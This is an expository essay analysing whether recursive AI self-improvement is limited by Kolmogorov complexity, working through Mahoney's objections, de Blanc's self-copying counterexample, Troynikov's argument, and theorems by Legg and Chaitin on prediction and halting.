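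The objection about solved games is correct, but programs can still improve at a game like tic-tac-toe until they play it perfectly. Mahoney notes that factoring avoids this problem because the parent can always set larger numbers to factor.

He considered it more serious that "There are no provably hard problems." People think factoring is hard because many have tried and failed to do it quickly, so an agent that succeeds shows only that it is slightly more intelligent than the group that failed.

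This claim is too strong as worded. Mahoney himself mentions the halting problem (deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop), which no program can solve in general. Computer scientists have also proved that some solvable problems require enormous amounts of time, such as finding the best move in a version of chess played on boards of any size. But nobody has proved that any problem whose solutions are quick to check, including factoring, is hard in this sense. This is the open question of whether P equals NP.

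However, a parent doesn't need such a proof. It only needs to know that it failed to pass the test within, say, an hour and that the child succeeded. One step of improvement only requires the child to be slightly better than the group that failed, and the child can then set a harder test for its own children. Without the proof, though, we don't know how long the test will stay useful. If some generation found a fast method for factoring, factoring larger numbers would mostly test how much computing time an agent has.

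Mahoney's third objection is that "Choosing a set of hard problems still requires as much intelligence as solving them." He points out that a type of problem can be hard in general and still have many easy cases. The subset-sum problem, for example, is to find numbers in a list that add up to zero. If the list is 1, 2, 3 and so on, it obviously has no solution, and if it also includes −1, the answer is −1 and 1.

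This is a good reason to choose test cases carefully, but factoring is a counterexample to the general claim. Many large numbers are easy to factor, such as even ones, but a parent can avoid these by multiplying two large random primes, which programs can find quickly. As far as anyone knows, the products are hard to factor, and producing them takes very little computation. They might still turn out to be easy to factor, which is the previous objection.

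In his last model, the parent and its modified copy again play to the death, setting each other problems that are easy to check but not necessarily hard to solve. He thought this would fail because the child is less intelligent than its parent on average, and the contest doesn't detect intelligence well enough to compensate.

This is his best objection, and whether it succeeds depends on how rare better children are and how often the weaker player wins. Suppose that one child in 100 is better than its parent, the other 99 are worse, and the weaker player wins a single contest 5% of the time. Out of 100 children, about five worse ones and one better one will replace their parents. Only 16% of the replacements are improvements, so the line will probably decline. If parent and child instead play a best-of-five match with independent results, the weaker player wins only about 0.12% of matches,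 and about 90% of replacements are improvements. Testing for longer has made the parent a much better judge without making it more intelligent. If only one child in a million were better, though, the match would have to be far longer, and no number of games would help if the contest measured the wrong ability.

### The bootstrap fallacy and a possible threshold

None of this shows that improvement can continue indefinitely. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, discusses the view that it can't. Supporters of this view called the idea of an unboundedly self-improving machine the "bootstrap fallacy", and pointed to decades of learning programs that improved for a while and then stalled. The most cited were Douglas Lenat's AM and Eurisko, which searched for new concepts and rules and seemed to work well before they stopped making progress.

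Hall accepts this record but asks whether it covers all possible machines. A learner might be able to improve itself without limit once it passes a certain level of ability, which he calls universality, a term borrowed from the universal machines of computing. If learning has such a threshold, failures below it are weak evidence of what happens above it. Von Neumann proposed a similar threshold for automata, in the form of a critical size.

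He also distinguishes the ability to make an equal from unlimited improvement. If people can build an AI as intelligent as themselves, that AI could build another, and the series could continue forever without any gain in intelligence. So refuting the maker principle isn't enough to establish universality.

One of Hall's arguments against universality is that chimpanzees learn but will never build even a chimp-level AI, however long they work on it, so human learning may be limited too. Another is that every learner needs a bias towards some kinds of pattern. A strong bias makes learning fast but narrow, while a weak one makes it too slow for sizeable problems. On this view, any practical learner must be limited.

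Hall finds the scientific community the most convincing evidence on the other side. Individual scientists have limited memories and short lives, and often get stuck with the wrong assumptions. A community can try many assumptions, keep those that fit some part of the world, and pass on the results. He sees no limit to what science can learn, and argues that anyone who could build a machine with human-level intelligence could also build a community of them. He suspects that the average person falls just below the threshold for unlimited improvement, and concludes that AI systems would have to reach the level of research scientists, and work as a community, to cross it.

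A few centuries of scientific progress are strong evidence against the maker principle, because scientists have repeatedly taught students who went on to solve problems that had defeated their teachers. That progress is weak evidence that there is no limit. The example also applies less to machines cut off from the world, because scientists keep gaining new information by running experiments and building new instruments.

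## What a Turing machine can and cannot output

The complexity argument avoids the difficulty of comparing abilities, because algorithmic complexity, K, is an exactly defined number, and a theorem limits how far the K of a machine's output can exceed the K of the machine. Mahoney's claim that a Turing machine cannot output a machine of greater algorithmic complexity is close to that theorem, but it omits two of the theorem's terms and is false without them.

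### The theorem and its proof

A function f is computable if some Turing machine can work out f(x) from x. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, lists this among the basic properties of K:

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c.

K(f) is the length of the shortest program that computes f, and c is a constant number of bits that doesn't depend on f or x. The output can be at most c bits more complex than the input and the function combined.

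To prove this, take the shortest program that prints x and the shortest program that computes f. Put a short instruction in front of them that runs the first program, gives its output to the second, and prints the result. The combined program prints f(x) and is K(x) + K(f) + c bits long, where c is the length of the instruction. The shortest program that prints f(x) can't be longer than this.

The theorem sets an upper limit on the output's complexity but no lower limit. For example, let x be a record of a million coin flips. If f reverses the order of the flips, the output has almost the same K as x, since a short program turns each into the other. If f counts the heads, the output fits in 20 bits, so nearly all of the complexity is lost.

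When two programs stand side by side, the machine has to know where one ends and the other begins. Hutter therefore defines K using programs that mark their own ends, and K has that meaning from here on, which changes its values only slightly. One way to mark the end is in a paper by Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil (2016), *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence*. It puts the string's length in front of the string, and in front of that a row of 1s, one for each binary digit of the length, and a 0. The string 10110 has five digits, and 5 is 101 in binary, so the marked version is 1110 101 10110, which is seven bits longer. With unmarked programs, joining two descriptions costs extra. *Kolmogorov Complexity and the Garden of Eden Theorem* (2012) puts the extra cost at twice the logarithm of the smaller complexity, or about 20 bits if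 that complexity is 1,000 bits. (All logarithms here are to base 2.)

To apply the theorem to machines, let M be a machine that runs without input and prints the rule table of another machine, M'. Let x be M's own table, and let f be the operation of running a table on an empty tape and returning whatever is there when the machine stops. This f is the same for every machine, so K(f) is one more constant, and the theorem becomes

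K(M') ≤ K(M) + c.

The constant is now the length of an instruction to run a given rule table and print the result. Most of that instruction is a simulator for Turing machines. *Differential information theory* (2021) gives an even tighter bound, in which a computation's final output is at most one bit more complex than its starting state. There, the description of the starting state already includes everything needed to run the computation, and the extra bit records that it has finished.

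Some statements of the theorem leave out K(f). *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) states the theorem as K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + c, where the constant c may depend on f. The two forms agree when f is fixed. When f varies, the shorter form hides how much information f itself can add to the output. For example, a function with a large table of data built into it can add all of that data.

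The theorem holds for any universal machine used to define K, although c may differ, because switching machines changes K by at most the length of a translator. *Thermodynamic costs of Turing Machines* (2019) notes that this makes specifying the universal machine unnecessary for many purposes.

The choice of universal machine does matter when comparing two particular machines. Suppose the translators between two universal machines are 300 bits long. Machine A might have a K of 1,000 and machine B a K of 1,010 on the first universal machine, while A has 1,200 and B has 900 on the second. Which of them is more complex depends on the universal machine chosen. So a claim that no machine can output one of "greater" complexity, with no allowance for a constant, can't be a fact about the machines alone.

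### Two counterexamples

One counterexample uses the input, which Mahoney's line doesn't mention. A machine that copies its input needs only a few rules, but it can output any machine written on its tape, however complex. This is consistent with the theorem, because the upper bound on the output's complexity includes K(x), the complexity of the input. Mahoney would probably have dismissed the example, since his post excludes simulations in which agents receive outside information on how to improve.

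Peter de Blanc's counterexample needs no input. He imagined a machine that stores a model number in its memory and prints a copy of itself with that number raised by one.

A machine can print a copy of itself, which is much easier than simulating itself. *Machine Self-Reference* describes a robot with a transparent front that reads its own program in a mirror and copies it onto a board. Yampolskiy argues that a system that tries to model itself needs all its memory for the model and has none left to record the result, which leads to an infinite regress of self-models. The robot avoids this regress because the copy is outside it.

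A program can do the same without a mirror if it stores its instructions a second time as data. An English version is: *Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"* Anyone who follows this instruction writes out an exact copy of it. The only other thing De Blanc's machine has to do is add one to a number.

His argument then runs:

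1. The first machine and its descendants all have different model numbers, so they are infinitely many different machines.
2. Let k be the complexity of the first machine. There are fewer than 2^(k+1) programs of k bits or less, and each prints at most one machine, so only finitely many machines have complexity k or less.
3. Some descendant must therefore have a complexity above k. Let machine N be the earliest one that does.
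4. Machine N − 1 has complexity k or less, and it prints machine N. It has therefore output a machine more complex than itself.

This proof is valid and refutes the claim as worded, but it doesn't identify which machine N is. If k is 1,000 bits, step 2 guarantees only that N appears within the first 2^1001 generations, a number with 302 digits. N will almost certainly appear far sooner, because most model numbers take more bits to describe than the number 1 does.

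No general method can calculate N, because no program can compute K. *Theoretical Computer Science for the Working Category Theorist* (2017) proves this with the same ceiling on outputs. Suppose some program could compute K. Another program could then use it to go through all strings in order and print the first one with a complexity above n. This second program would contain the K-calculator, a few instructions and the number n, so its length would be a constant plus about log n. If the constant were 2,000 bits and n were 10,000, a program of about 2,014 bits would print a string that no program of 10,000 bits or less can print, which is a contradiction.

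Hernández-Orozco and colleagues prove a more general version of de Blanc's result. They consider systems that follow a fixed computable rule from a fixed starting state. Such a system goes through infinitely many different states if and only if, for every moment, there is a later one at which its complexity is greater. They wanted to define open-ended evolution, the continual appearance of new and sometimes more complex organisms, and found this condition too easy to satisfy. For example, a program that prints every string in order would meet it.

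They therefore propose a stricter condition, that complexity must also not fall much along the way. De Blanc's machines would fail it because the model number of generation 1,099,511,627,776 has a very short description, 2^40, which makes that machine simpler than most of the ones just before it.

### Growth over many generations

Applying the single-generation bound repeatedly overstates de Blanc's loophole. If c were 100 bits and every generation added the maximum, a million generations could add 100 million bits.

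A better bound comes from describing the whole line at once. To print generation n, a program needs the first machine, the number n and an instruction to run the machine, then run whatever it prints, and so on until generation n. The loop appears only once in the program, however many times the computer goes round it. Therefore

K(Mₙ) ≤ K(M₁) + K(n) + c,

and by another of Hutter's listed properties, K(n) is at most log n + 2 log log n plus a constant. The log n term is the number itself in binary, and the smaller term pays for marking where it ends.

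A million has 20 binary digits and a trillion has 40, so the line can gain at most about 20 bits in a million generations and about 40 in a trillion, apart from the constant. Forty bits would store five letters of ordinary text. With the end-marking code described above, the limits are 31 and 53 bits. If the first machine has a K of ten million bits, its trillionth-generation descendant has a K of at most about 10,000,050 bits.

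De Blanc's line gains most of these bits. Fewer than 1,024 programs are shorter than ten bits, so at most about one in a thousand of the first million model numbers has a description that short. The bound also applies to a line in which every generation rewrites all of its code by some elaborate method, because the only extra information needed to specify the millionth machine is its position in the line, however different it looks from the first.

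This lets a defender of the complexity argument revise it to say that a machine running without input can't output a machine of much greater complexity, and neither can its descendants within any realistic number of generations. The revised claim is true and nearly as strong as the original. McCabe was right to call de Blanc's objection correct but not really the point.

### Mahoney's formal model

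In a later paper, Mahoney applies the same reasoning to programs that improve themselves as well as copy themselves. In Yampolskiy's account, a goal is a function G that gives every natural number a score. Program P receives the input t and runs for up to t steps on a fixed universal machine. P(t) is the number it prints, or 0 if it hasn't stopped by then.

A program has the goal G at time t if more time never lowers its score and eventually raises it. Program Q improves on program P if both have the goal G and Q scores higher than P for some t. A third condition is garbled in Yampolskiy's paper, but it was probably that P must not overtake Q and stay ahead permanently.

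Mahoney then lets programs accept −1 as a special input that makes them print another program. P₁ is recursively self-improving if P₁(−1) is P₂, P₂(−1) is P₃, and so on forever, with each program improving on the one before.

Reddy (2020), in *Artificial Superintelligence*, repeats the definition and suggests a program whose goal is to find large prime numbers within t steps. It would change its own source code, test whether the changed versions find larger primes, and receive no information except that code.

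A much less interesting program also meets the definition. Let the score of a number be the number itself. Let program Pᵢ print i × t when it receives t, and print Pᵢ₊₁ when it receives −1. This is de Blanc's machine with the model number used as a multiplier. Each program outscores the one that printed it once t is large enough for both to finish in time, and the sequence never ends. So recursive self-improvement is possible in this formal sense. This answers one of Mahoney's complaints in his 2008 post, that nobody had a non-evolutionary model of it.

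It is a weak answer, because these programs improve only at printing large numbers. The example also supports Mahoney's own criticism of his definition, since P₁ alone prints larger numbers as t increases.

The earlier proof also works for his O(log n) bound on K(Pₙ), since P₁ and n are enough to specify Pₙ. The O notation ignores constant factors and the complexity of P₁, which may be enormous but doesn't depend on n.

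Yampolskiy takes this to imply that "a very limited amount of knowledge gain would be possible in practice". That follows if knowledge means bits of K, but if it means ability, the argument also needs the premise that more able programs are more complex. The multiplying programs give that premise little support. The millionth scores a million times as high as the first but is only about 20 bits more complex.

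In the next sentence, Yampolskiy mentions that Yudkowsky has considered logarithmic returns on cognitive reinvestment. This logarithm has little to do with Mahoney's, which comes from a theorem about the length of descriptions. Yudkowsky's is one possible assumption about how much each round of self-improvement yields.

### Closed systems

Yudkowsky makes the same small mistake as Mahoney, although he argues against the complexity argument. In *Complexity and Intelligence* he writes that "no closed system can ever increase in Kolmogorov complexity" (K) without a source of true randomness, and later that K is provably constant for closed systems. Both statements need correcting, because K can rise slightly and fall a great deal.

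Hernández-Orozco and colleagues give a bound on the rise in complexity, like the one for generations of machines. The state of a closed system after t steps has complexity at most K(rule) + K(starting state) + K(t) + c, because a program can apply the rule t times to the starting state. A sealed computer that takes three billion steps a second for a year takes about 9.5 × 10^16 steps, a number with 57 binary digits. *Semi-Countable Sets and their Application to Search Problems* (2019) puts the number of computational steps in the universe since the Big Bang at 10^123. If the universe were deterministic, those steps would have produced about 400 bits of complexity.

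Physicists get the same rate from the same argument. According to *The Second Law of Quantum Complexity* (2017), the K of a quantum state evolving under a fixed law generally grows like log t at intermediate times. A program for that state has to contain the starting state, the law and the time, and only the description of the time gets longer. *Causality* (2016) proposes using this limit to tell deterministic systems from indeterministic ones. If K grows faster than log t, the system isn't both closed and deterministic, so random bits or outside data must be entering it.

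Yudkowsky illustrates his claim with a program that simulates the evolution of 10^44 organisms, stops after a predefined number of generations and prints the highest-scoring one. He says the winner is no more complex than the code for the tournament. This is right, apart from the usual constant, because the code includes the number of generations. But if someone watching the simulation chooses when to stop it, specifying the leader also requires the generation number, which takes up to 40 bits if there are a trillion generations. If they pick an arbitrary organism instead of the winner, they may need up to 147 bits to specify which of the 10^44 it was.

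Hernández-Orozco and colleagues explain that if a machine stops by itself, the number of steps it takes can't be much more complex than the machine, because a short program can run the machine and count the steps. This is true even if the machine runs for an astronomically long time.

As a result, a machine can pass through states far more complex than its final output. *Differential information theory* gives the example of a program that writes a row of 2^k ones and stops. If k is 1,000, the program and the K of the finished row are both tiny. While the program runs, though, most of the lengths the row passes through take nearly 1,000 bits to specify. The complexity of the tape therefore rises by almost 1,000 bits, then falls back as the row reaches its full length. This fits the logarithmic bound because writing the row takes about 2^1000 steps.

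A closed system can also lose complexity quickly and permanently. If a sealed computer holds a million random bits and overwrites them with zeros, the K of its memory falls by nearly a million bits.

A reversible system can't do this, because its present state always determines its past. *An All-Or-Nothing Flavor to the Church-Turing Hypothesis* (2017) shows that the K of such a system can fall by at most K(t) plus a constant in time t. To recover the starting state from the present one, a program can try every possible starting state, run each forward for t steps, and stop at the one that produces the present state. So the starting state can't be more complex than the present state, the time and that short program together. For a closed, deterministic and reversible system, Yudkowsky's "constant" is nearly correct, since K never moves more than about log t from where it began. An ordinary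 computer is such a system only if the description includes the surroundings that absorb its waste heat.

### One machine, every machine, and a machine on the tape

So far, "outputting" a machine has meant printing only its rule table. The theorem looks false to anyone who uses "output" more loosely.

A program that prints all 1,000-bit strings need only contain the number 1,000 and a few instructions, so the full list has a very low K. The list is simpler than almost every string on it, since more than 99.9% of them have a K of at least 990. This is because there are far fewer programs shorter than 990 bits than there are 1,000-bit strings. Picking out one string requires giving its position in the list, a number of up to 1,000 bits that is usually about as long as the string itself.

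Yudkowsky makes the same point about the whole universe. Suppose a program starts from the laws of physics and simulates all of space and time and every quantum branch. Its output includes every planet, living thing and machine that ever exists, but the K of that output is only the length of the laws, which he puts at "500 bits, or whatever" they turn out to need. Earth alone has a much higher K than the universe that contains it, because a program that prints only Earth must also specify where Earth is. With so many quantum branches, he expects this to take about as much information as listing the positions of all Earth's atoms.

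The figure of 500 bits is a guess. It assumes that the universe is computable and that its starting conditions need no long description. If quantum events are truly random and only one branch is real, the actual history of the universe may have an enormous K. The logic of the example doesn't depend on any of this, as the list of strings shows. The example is also consistent with the theorem. If f takes a universe and an address and returns whatever is at that address, then K(planet) is at most K(universe) + K(address) + c, and nearly all of the planet's complexity can be in its address.

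A short program can similarly print the rule table of every Turing machine, one after another without end. It eventually prints machines with a K of a billion bits, so if printing a list that includes a machine counts as outputting it, there is no limit on the complexity of what a simple machine can output. One commenter on *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* gave a related counterexample to the complexity argument, a Turing machine that runs all possible Turing machines. It can run the first machine for one step, then the first two for one step each, then the first three, and so on, so that machines that never stop don't prevent the others from running.

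A list of every machine isn't much use to someone who wants a good one, since they still have to find it. Giving its position on the list can take as many bits as describing the machine itself. If they instead use a short test and take the first machine on the list that passes, the theorem applies again, and the chosen machine can't be much more complex than the test, though it might still be excellent at what the test measures.

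A simple machine can also run a very complex one that it receives as input. A universal machine's own K stays the same however complex the program on its tape is, and K(x) measures the complexity of that program. So a machine can behave like one far more complex than itself without violating the theorem, as long as the input supplies the extra complexity.

### The text of a program and what it computes

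So far, the K of a machine has been the K of its rule table. Another natural definition is the length of the shortest program that does the same thing as the machine. *Thermodynamic costs of Turing Machines* defines the complexity of a computable function this way, and *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) also defines complexity separately for strings and for functions.

The K of a program's text can be far larger than the complexity of the function the program computes. Suppose a programmer takes a short program that adds two numbers and pastes a million random decimal digits into a comment, which the computer ignores. The K of the text rises by more than three million bits, about 3.3 for each digit. The complexity of the function doesn't change, because the original short program still computes it. The function can never be more complex than the text by more than a constant,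 because the text is enough to compute the function.

People who argue about self-improvement don't always specify which measure of complexity they mean. *Contra Anton* quotes an argument that defines a program's complexity as the length of the shortest string that "can express that program". Expressing a program could mean reproducing its text or doing the same job with a shorter program.

A claim like Mahoney's can fail by any amount when it concerns the function a program computes rather than the program's text. For example, a parent program can store a table of a million random bits but answer 0 to every question numbered from 1 to a million. When it receives −1, it prints a child program that contains the same table and answers each question with the corresponding bit, so question 17 gets the 17th bit. The parent's answers to these questions have a complexity of a few bits, plus the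 usual constant, while the child's have a complexity of about a million bits, even though the parent received nothing from outside. The child's text is no more complex than the parent's, apart from a constant, because the table was in the parent from the start.

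## Whether greater ability requires greater complexity

The theorem on outputs limits a successor's ability only if a more capable machine must be more complex. Anton Troynikov, who posts on Twitter as @atroyn, argues that it must. *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, quotes most of his argument.

### Troynikov's argument

In outline, the argument runs:

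1. Intelligence is the ability to make correct predictions about the world from the available information.
2. Every program that makes predictions has a complexity k, the length of the shortest string that can express the program.
3. A more intelligent program predicts more of the world more accurately. It therefore expresses more of the world's complexity, and its k must be higher.
4. For recursive self-improvement, a program p1 must output a program p2 that predicts better, so p2 must have a higher k than p1.
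5. No program can output a program with a higher k than its own, so recursive self-improvement is impossible.

The definition in step 1 is narrow, since a program can predict well and still choose badly, but it's reasonable for testing the rest of the argument. Step 5 is nearly true if k refers to the program's text, because the output's complexity can then exceed the program's by only a small constant. So the argument depends on step 3.

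Troynikov supports step 3 with a proof by contradiction. He supposes that a program p0 predicts as accurately as p1 but has a lower k, and says this is impossible because k1 was supposed to be "the minimal expression of intelligence at that level". But step 2 defines k1 as the length of the shortest way to express p1 itself. A different, much shorter program may predict equally well, and a commenter on the post identifies this as the likely source of the confusion.

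The reply on LessWrong is that bad predictors can be arbitrarily complex. An ideal reasoner that updates its beliefs by the rules of probability needs only a set of starting probabilities, which a short description can specify. A worse reasoner makes mistakes, and specifying them may take any number of bits. For example, a good rain-forecasting program could be given a table of a million random bits, one for each of the next million days, and made to reverse its forecast on days marked 1. It would then be about a million bits more complex and no more accurate than a coin flip.

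The reply is less convincing about the ideal reasoner. Its example is Ray Solomonoff's method, which gives higher starting probabilities to sequences with shorter programs and which no computer can carry out exactly. The post mentions in passing that a computer would have to approximate the method, and a theorem by Shane Legg, discussed below, limits what any approximation can do. The rain example is still enough to refute step 3, because it doesn't depend on an ideal reasoner.

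Another commenter objects that Troynikov's argument would also rule out evolution and children's learning. This objection is weaker, because species and children constantly receive information from outside, and Troynikov could reply that his argument concerns programs that don't.

### A table and a formula

One commenter compares two programs that predict the path of a ball thrown on the Moon. The first stores a hundred measured positions and draws straight lines between them. The second uses the equations of motion:

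x = x₀ + ut

y = y₀ + vt − ½gt²

Here x₀ and y₀ are the ball's starting coordinates, u and v are its starting horizontal and vertical speeds, g is the Moon's gravity and t is the time.

Storing a hundred positions at 16 bits per coordinate takes 100 × 2 × 16 = 3,200 bits. The second program needs five numbers, or 80 bits, plus the formula, which is very short in any language with arithmetic built in.

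The second program also predicts better. Suppose someone throws the ball upwards at 8.1 metres per second, and a camera records the hundred positions during the first five seconds. Lunar gravity is about 1.62 metres per second squared, so after five seconds the ball is at the top of its path, about 20 metres above the thrower's hand. If the first program extends its last straight line for another five seconds, it predicts that the ball will still be about 20 metres up, while the formula correctly predicts that it will be back at the height of the hand.

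A defender of step 3 could object that the table's complexity can be less than its length of 3,200 bits. If the measurements were perfect, a short program could use the formula to print the whole table. But real measurements contain errors. If the last four bits of each coordinate are random error, the table contains 800 bits that almost certainly no program can compress much. Its complexity is then still several times that of the formula, and the extra bits make its predictions worse.

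A parent program could start with the table and a standard curve-fitting routine, find the five numbers that bring the curve closest to the measurements, and print the second program. The second program would be simpler than its parent and predict better, and the parent would need no outside information after it started.

The same commenter gives another example, in which two rigid projectiles collide in a vacuum. One program has data on every atom of projectile A and none on projectile B. A second, much simpler program has the mass, position and velocity of each. The simpler program is again better, since it predicts the collision more accurately, but here the first program couldn't print the second without observing projectile B.

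### When the parent is the shortest program of its kind

Some commenters thought Troynikov meant that p1 is already the shortest program at its level of accuracy. This is the best reading of the argument because that assumption rules out both p0 and wasteful parents like the table.

Let L(a) be the length of the shortest program with an accuracy of at least a. Every program that is at least 90% accurate is also at least 80% accurate, so L(90%) can't be less than L(80%). If the parent is 80% accurate and has length L(80%), a more accurate child must be at least as long. But the child could be the same length, whereas step 4 requires it to be longer.

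Most small improvements in accuracy don't require a longer program. Suppose a test asks for a million yes-or-no predictions, and a 500-bit program can print all the right answers. A program that gets a perfect score then needs only those 500 bits and a few instructions, say 600 bits in total. Guessing scores 500,000 on average, so a perfect score is 500,000 one-point steps above guessing. L, the length of the shortest program that scores at least a given number of points, is a whole number of bits that never falls as the required score rises and never exceeds 600, so at most 600 of those steps can require a longer program.

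The defender could also assume that the parent is the best program of its length. A better child must then be at least one bit longer. But the theorem on outputs allows the child to exceed the parent by a constant, so Troynikov's contradiction follows only if the improvement requires more extra bits than that constant.

Few real programs come close to meeting these conditions. One commenter thinks the first self-improving AI, written by people, is unlikely to be the shortest program at its level of ability, and says its successor might not be either. Programmers regularly delete code without making a program worse. If a parent program contains unneeded code of this kind, a better child program can be shorter than its parent.

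Another commenter points out that the shortest predictor might work by self-improvement. It could be a short program that searches for better ways to predict and answers only when it has found a good one. Its complexity would stay the same throughout the search.

A few additional bits can sometimes greatly increase ability. McCabe notes that a billion PCs are probably within a few orders of magnitude of a single PC in complexity, but have far greater usefulness and potential thinking capacity. If the PCs are identical, describing them all requires only a description of one and the number one billion, which takes 30 bits. Together they could try as many possible factors of a large number in one second as a single PC could in about 32 years. Hutter's doubts about whether more copies mean more intelligence still apply to tasks that the PCs can't divide among themselves.

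### Learning every sequence up to a given complexity

Some abilities do require complexity, however. A commenter who thinks Troynikov's argument "may be onto something" links to *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, in which Legg proved in 2006 that a predictor able to learn every sequence up to complexity n must itself have a complexity of about n.

Legg's predictors are programs that take the beginning of an endless sequence of 0s and 1s as input and predict the next bit. They have unlimited time, memory and data. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes, even if nobody can tell when it has made its last one. The complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that prints it.

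The proof takes any predictor and constructs a sequence that defeats it. A program runs the predictor, prints the opposite of its guess, shows it the printed bit, and repeats. For example, suppose a predictor first guesses 0 and then always guesses that the last bit will repeat. The program prints 101010…, and the predictor gets every bit wrong. A cleverer predictor would learn that pattern, but the same method produces another sequence that it can't learn.

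The program that prints the defeating sequence consists of the predictor and a few extra instructions. So if a predictor has complexity k, it fails on some sequence of complexity at most k + c, where c is a constant. A predictor that learns every sequence up to complexity n must therefore have complexity at least n − c.

Legg also shows that predictors only slightly more complex than this exist. For n = 1,000, the predictor stores h, the number of programs of up to 1,000 bits that never stop printing. Storing h takes at most about 1,021 bits. To predict the next bit, the predictor runs all the programs of up to 1,000 bits in parallel until h of them have printed enough bits, then copies the next bit from one whose output matches the sequence so far. Eventually, only the programs that never stop printing will have printed enough bits, so the predictor ends up copying from a correct one. However,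 no general method can calculate h.

Legg's result and the theorem on outputs together give a correct version of the complexity argument. A machine without input can't print a predictor that learns every sequence up to a complexity far above the machine's own, which limits self-improvement in a closed system.

However, it applies only to learning every sequence up to that level of complexity. A predictor that always guesses 0 can learn a sequence that starts with a million random bits and continues with zeros forever. In Legg's other example, a random string repeats endlessly, and a short program that looks for repetition can learn the sequence by reusing the bits from the first pass.

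Legg also proves that one short program can learn to predict every sequence that isn't extremely slow to compute, meaning any sequence for which some program reaches the nth bit in fewer than 2^n steps for every n beyond some point. After seeing n bits, Legg's program runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps each, and predicts using the first one whose output matches those bits. The only sequences that require a complex predictor therefore "are practically impossible to compute," in his words. So the theorem gives no reason to think that forecasting rain or playing chess requires a complex program.

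This short program is too slow to use in practice. After 20 bits, it has to run about two million programs for two million steps each. After 100 bits, it needs more than 10^60 steps. A program that must answer within a second may well need to be much longer.

Legg notes that his theorem still holds if the measure of complexity includes computing time, because reversing a guess takes almost no extra time. For example, a predictor that takes a second per guess fails on some sequence that takes only slightly longer per bit to produce. But that sequence comes from a program that runs the predictor and outputs the opposite of each guess. An opponent with a copy of a chess program might be able to do something similar, but the weather doesn't depend on the program used to forecast it.

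### Deciding which programs halt

Yudkowsky's *Complexity and Intelligence* describes a similar limit on deciding which programs will eventually stop, or halt. Suppose a solver gives the right answer for every program of up to N bits. Build a program D that contains the solver, makes a copy of its own text as de Blanc's machine does, and runs the solver on that copy to predict whether D will halt. D runs forever if the solver's answer is yes and stops if it is no. The solver can't answer correctly about D, so D must be longer than N bits. Since D is only a constant number of bits longer than the solver, the solver's length can fall short of N by at most that constant.

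In *Irreducible Complexity in Pure Mathematics*, the mathematician Gregory Chaitin proves that no general solver exists, using much the same reasoning that shows no program can compute K. If such a solver existed, an N-bit program containing it could print a number with a complexity above 100N, which is impossible.

A few bits can be enough to determine which of many programs halt. In *From Philosophy to Program Size*, Chaitin observes that the answers to N questions about halting contain only about log₂ N bits of information. Suppose someone knows that exactly 613 of 1,000 programs will halt. They can run all 1,000 in parallel until 613 have stopped, and the others never will. The number 613 fits in 10 bits. *Relativity of Depth and Sophistication* (2020) applies the same method to all programs up to a given length. There are about two quadrillion bit strings of up to 50 bits, and a number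 of at most 51 bits is enough to determine which of them are programs that halt. But someone has to find that number first, and the last program to halt might run for longer than the age of the universe.

People have used the limit on solvers to argue that a mind must take in complexity from outside to get better at mathematics. Yudkowsky calls this a non sequitur. Even if a solver for all programs up to N bits needs a complexity of about N, adding complexity to a solver doesn't necessarily let it solve more. He points out that "swallowing a bucket of random bits" would increase your complexity too. In the example above, replacing 613 with a random number would break the method. With 700, the solver would wait forever for 87 more programs to stop, and with 500, it would wrongly classify 113 programs as never halting.

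This shows that more complexity doesn't guarantee more ability. The argument against closed systems needs the reverse claim, that more ability requires more complexity. The limit supports that claim only for a solver that is already as good as its complexity allows. Yudkowsky also points out that the limit is only an upper bound and that real solvers are far below it. He says he would "drop dead of shock" if a 500-state Turing machine solved the halting problem for all machines with up to 50 states. A solver that far below the limit could improve enormously without becoming more complex.

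The Busy Beaver problem, introduced by Tibor Radó in 1962, gives an idea of how far people fall below the limit set by their complexity. S(n) is the largest number of steps that any two-symbol Turing machine with n states can take before halting, if it starts on a blank tape. Anyone who knows S(n) can decide whether an n-state machine halts on a blank tape by running it for S(n) steps, because a machine still running after that will never stop. The first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (2025) proved that the fifth is 47,176,870, using Coq, a program that checks proofs. The people and computers that produced this proof were far more complex than a table of rules for five states.

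Ordinary mathematics may not allow much progress beyond this. *Hardness of busy beaver value BB(15)* (2021) describes a reported 748-state machine that searches for a contradiction in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. If ZFC is consistent, it can't prove that this machine runs forever. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson conjectures that ZFC can't determine even the busy beaver value for 20 states.

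But most practical questions about halting don't require a perfect solver. *Computing A Glimpse of Randomness* settled whether each program of up to 84 bits in one simple language halts, by running each for up to 100 instructions and proving that any still running would never stop. *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt* finds that few short programs run for a very long time and then stop. One can therefore be right about most short programs by running each for a while and guessing that any still running will never halt. *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited* (2015) also notes that the halting question is often not that hard. The limit on solvers applies only to those that make no mistakes on programs of up to N bits, and a tool that warns programmers about endless loops can be very useful without meeting that standard.

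Yudkowsky's most extreme example is another short program, 400 bits long, that simulates a universe in which a vast civilisation evolves and spends trillions of years doing science. Describing one particular human brain takes far more than 400 bits, but the civilisation would be much better at mathematics than that human. He assumes unlimited computing power, and nobody has shown that a program this short could produce such a civilisation. If one could, the program would have enormous mathematical ability and almost no complexity. He accepts that there would still be a limit, and expects that a self-improving mind without sensory input could never solve the Busy Beaver problem for 100 states.

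### Chaitin's theorem and the strength of a theory

Chaitin concluded from a theorem of his own that the complexity of a set of axioms determines what mathematicians can prove from it, which would link complexity to a much more familiar ability. As Raatikainen (1998) states the theorem in *On Interpreting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem*, every sound theory that includes basic arithmetic has a constant c such that the theory can't prove of any particular string that its complexity is above c. Yet infinitely many strings have a complexity above c.

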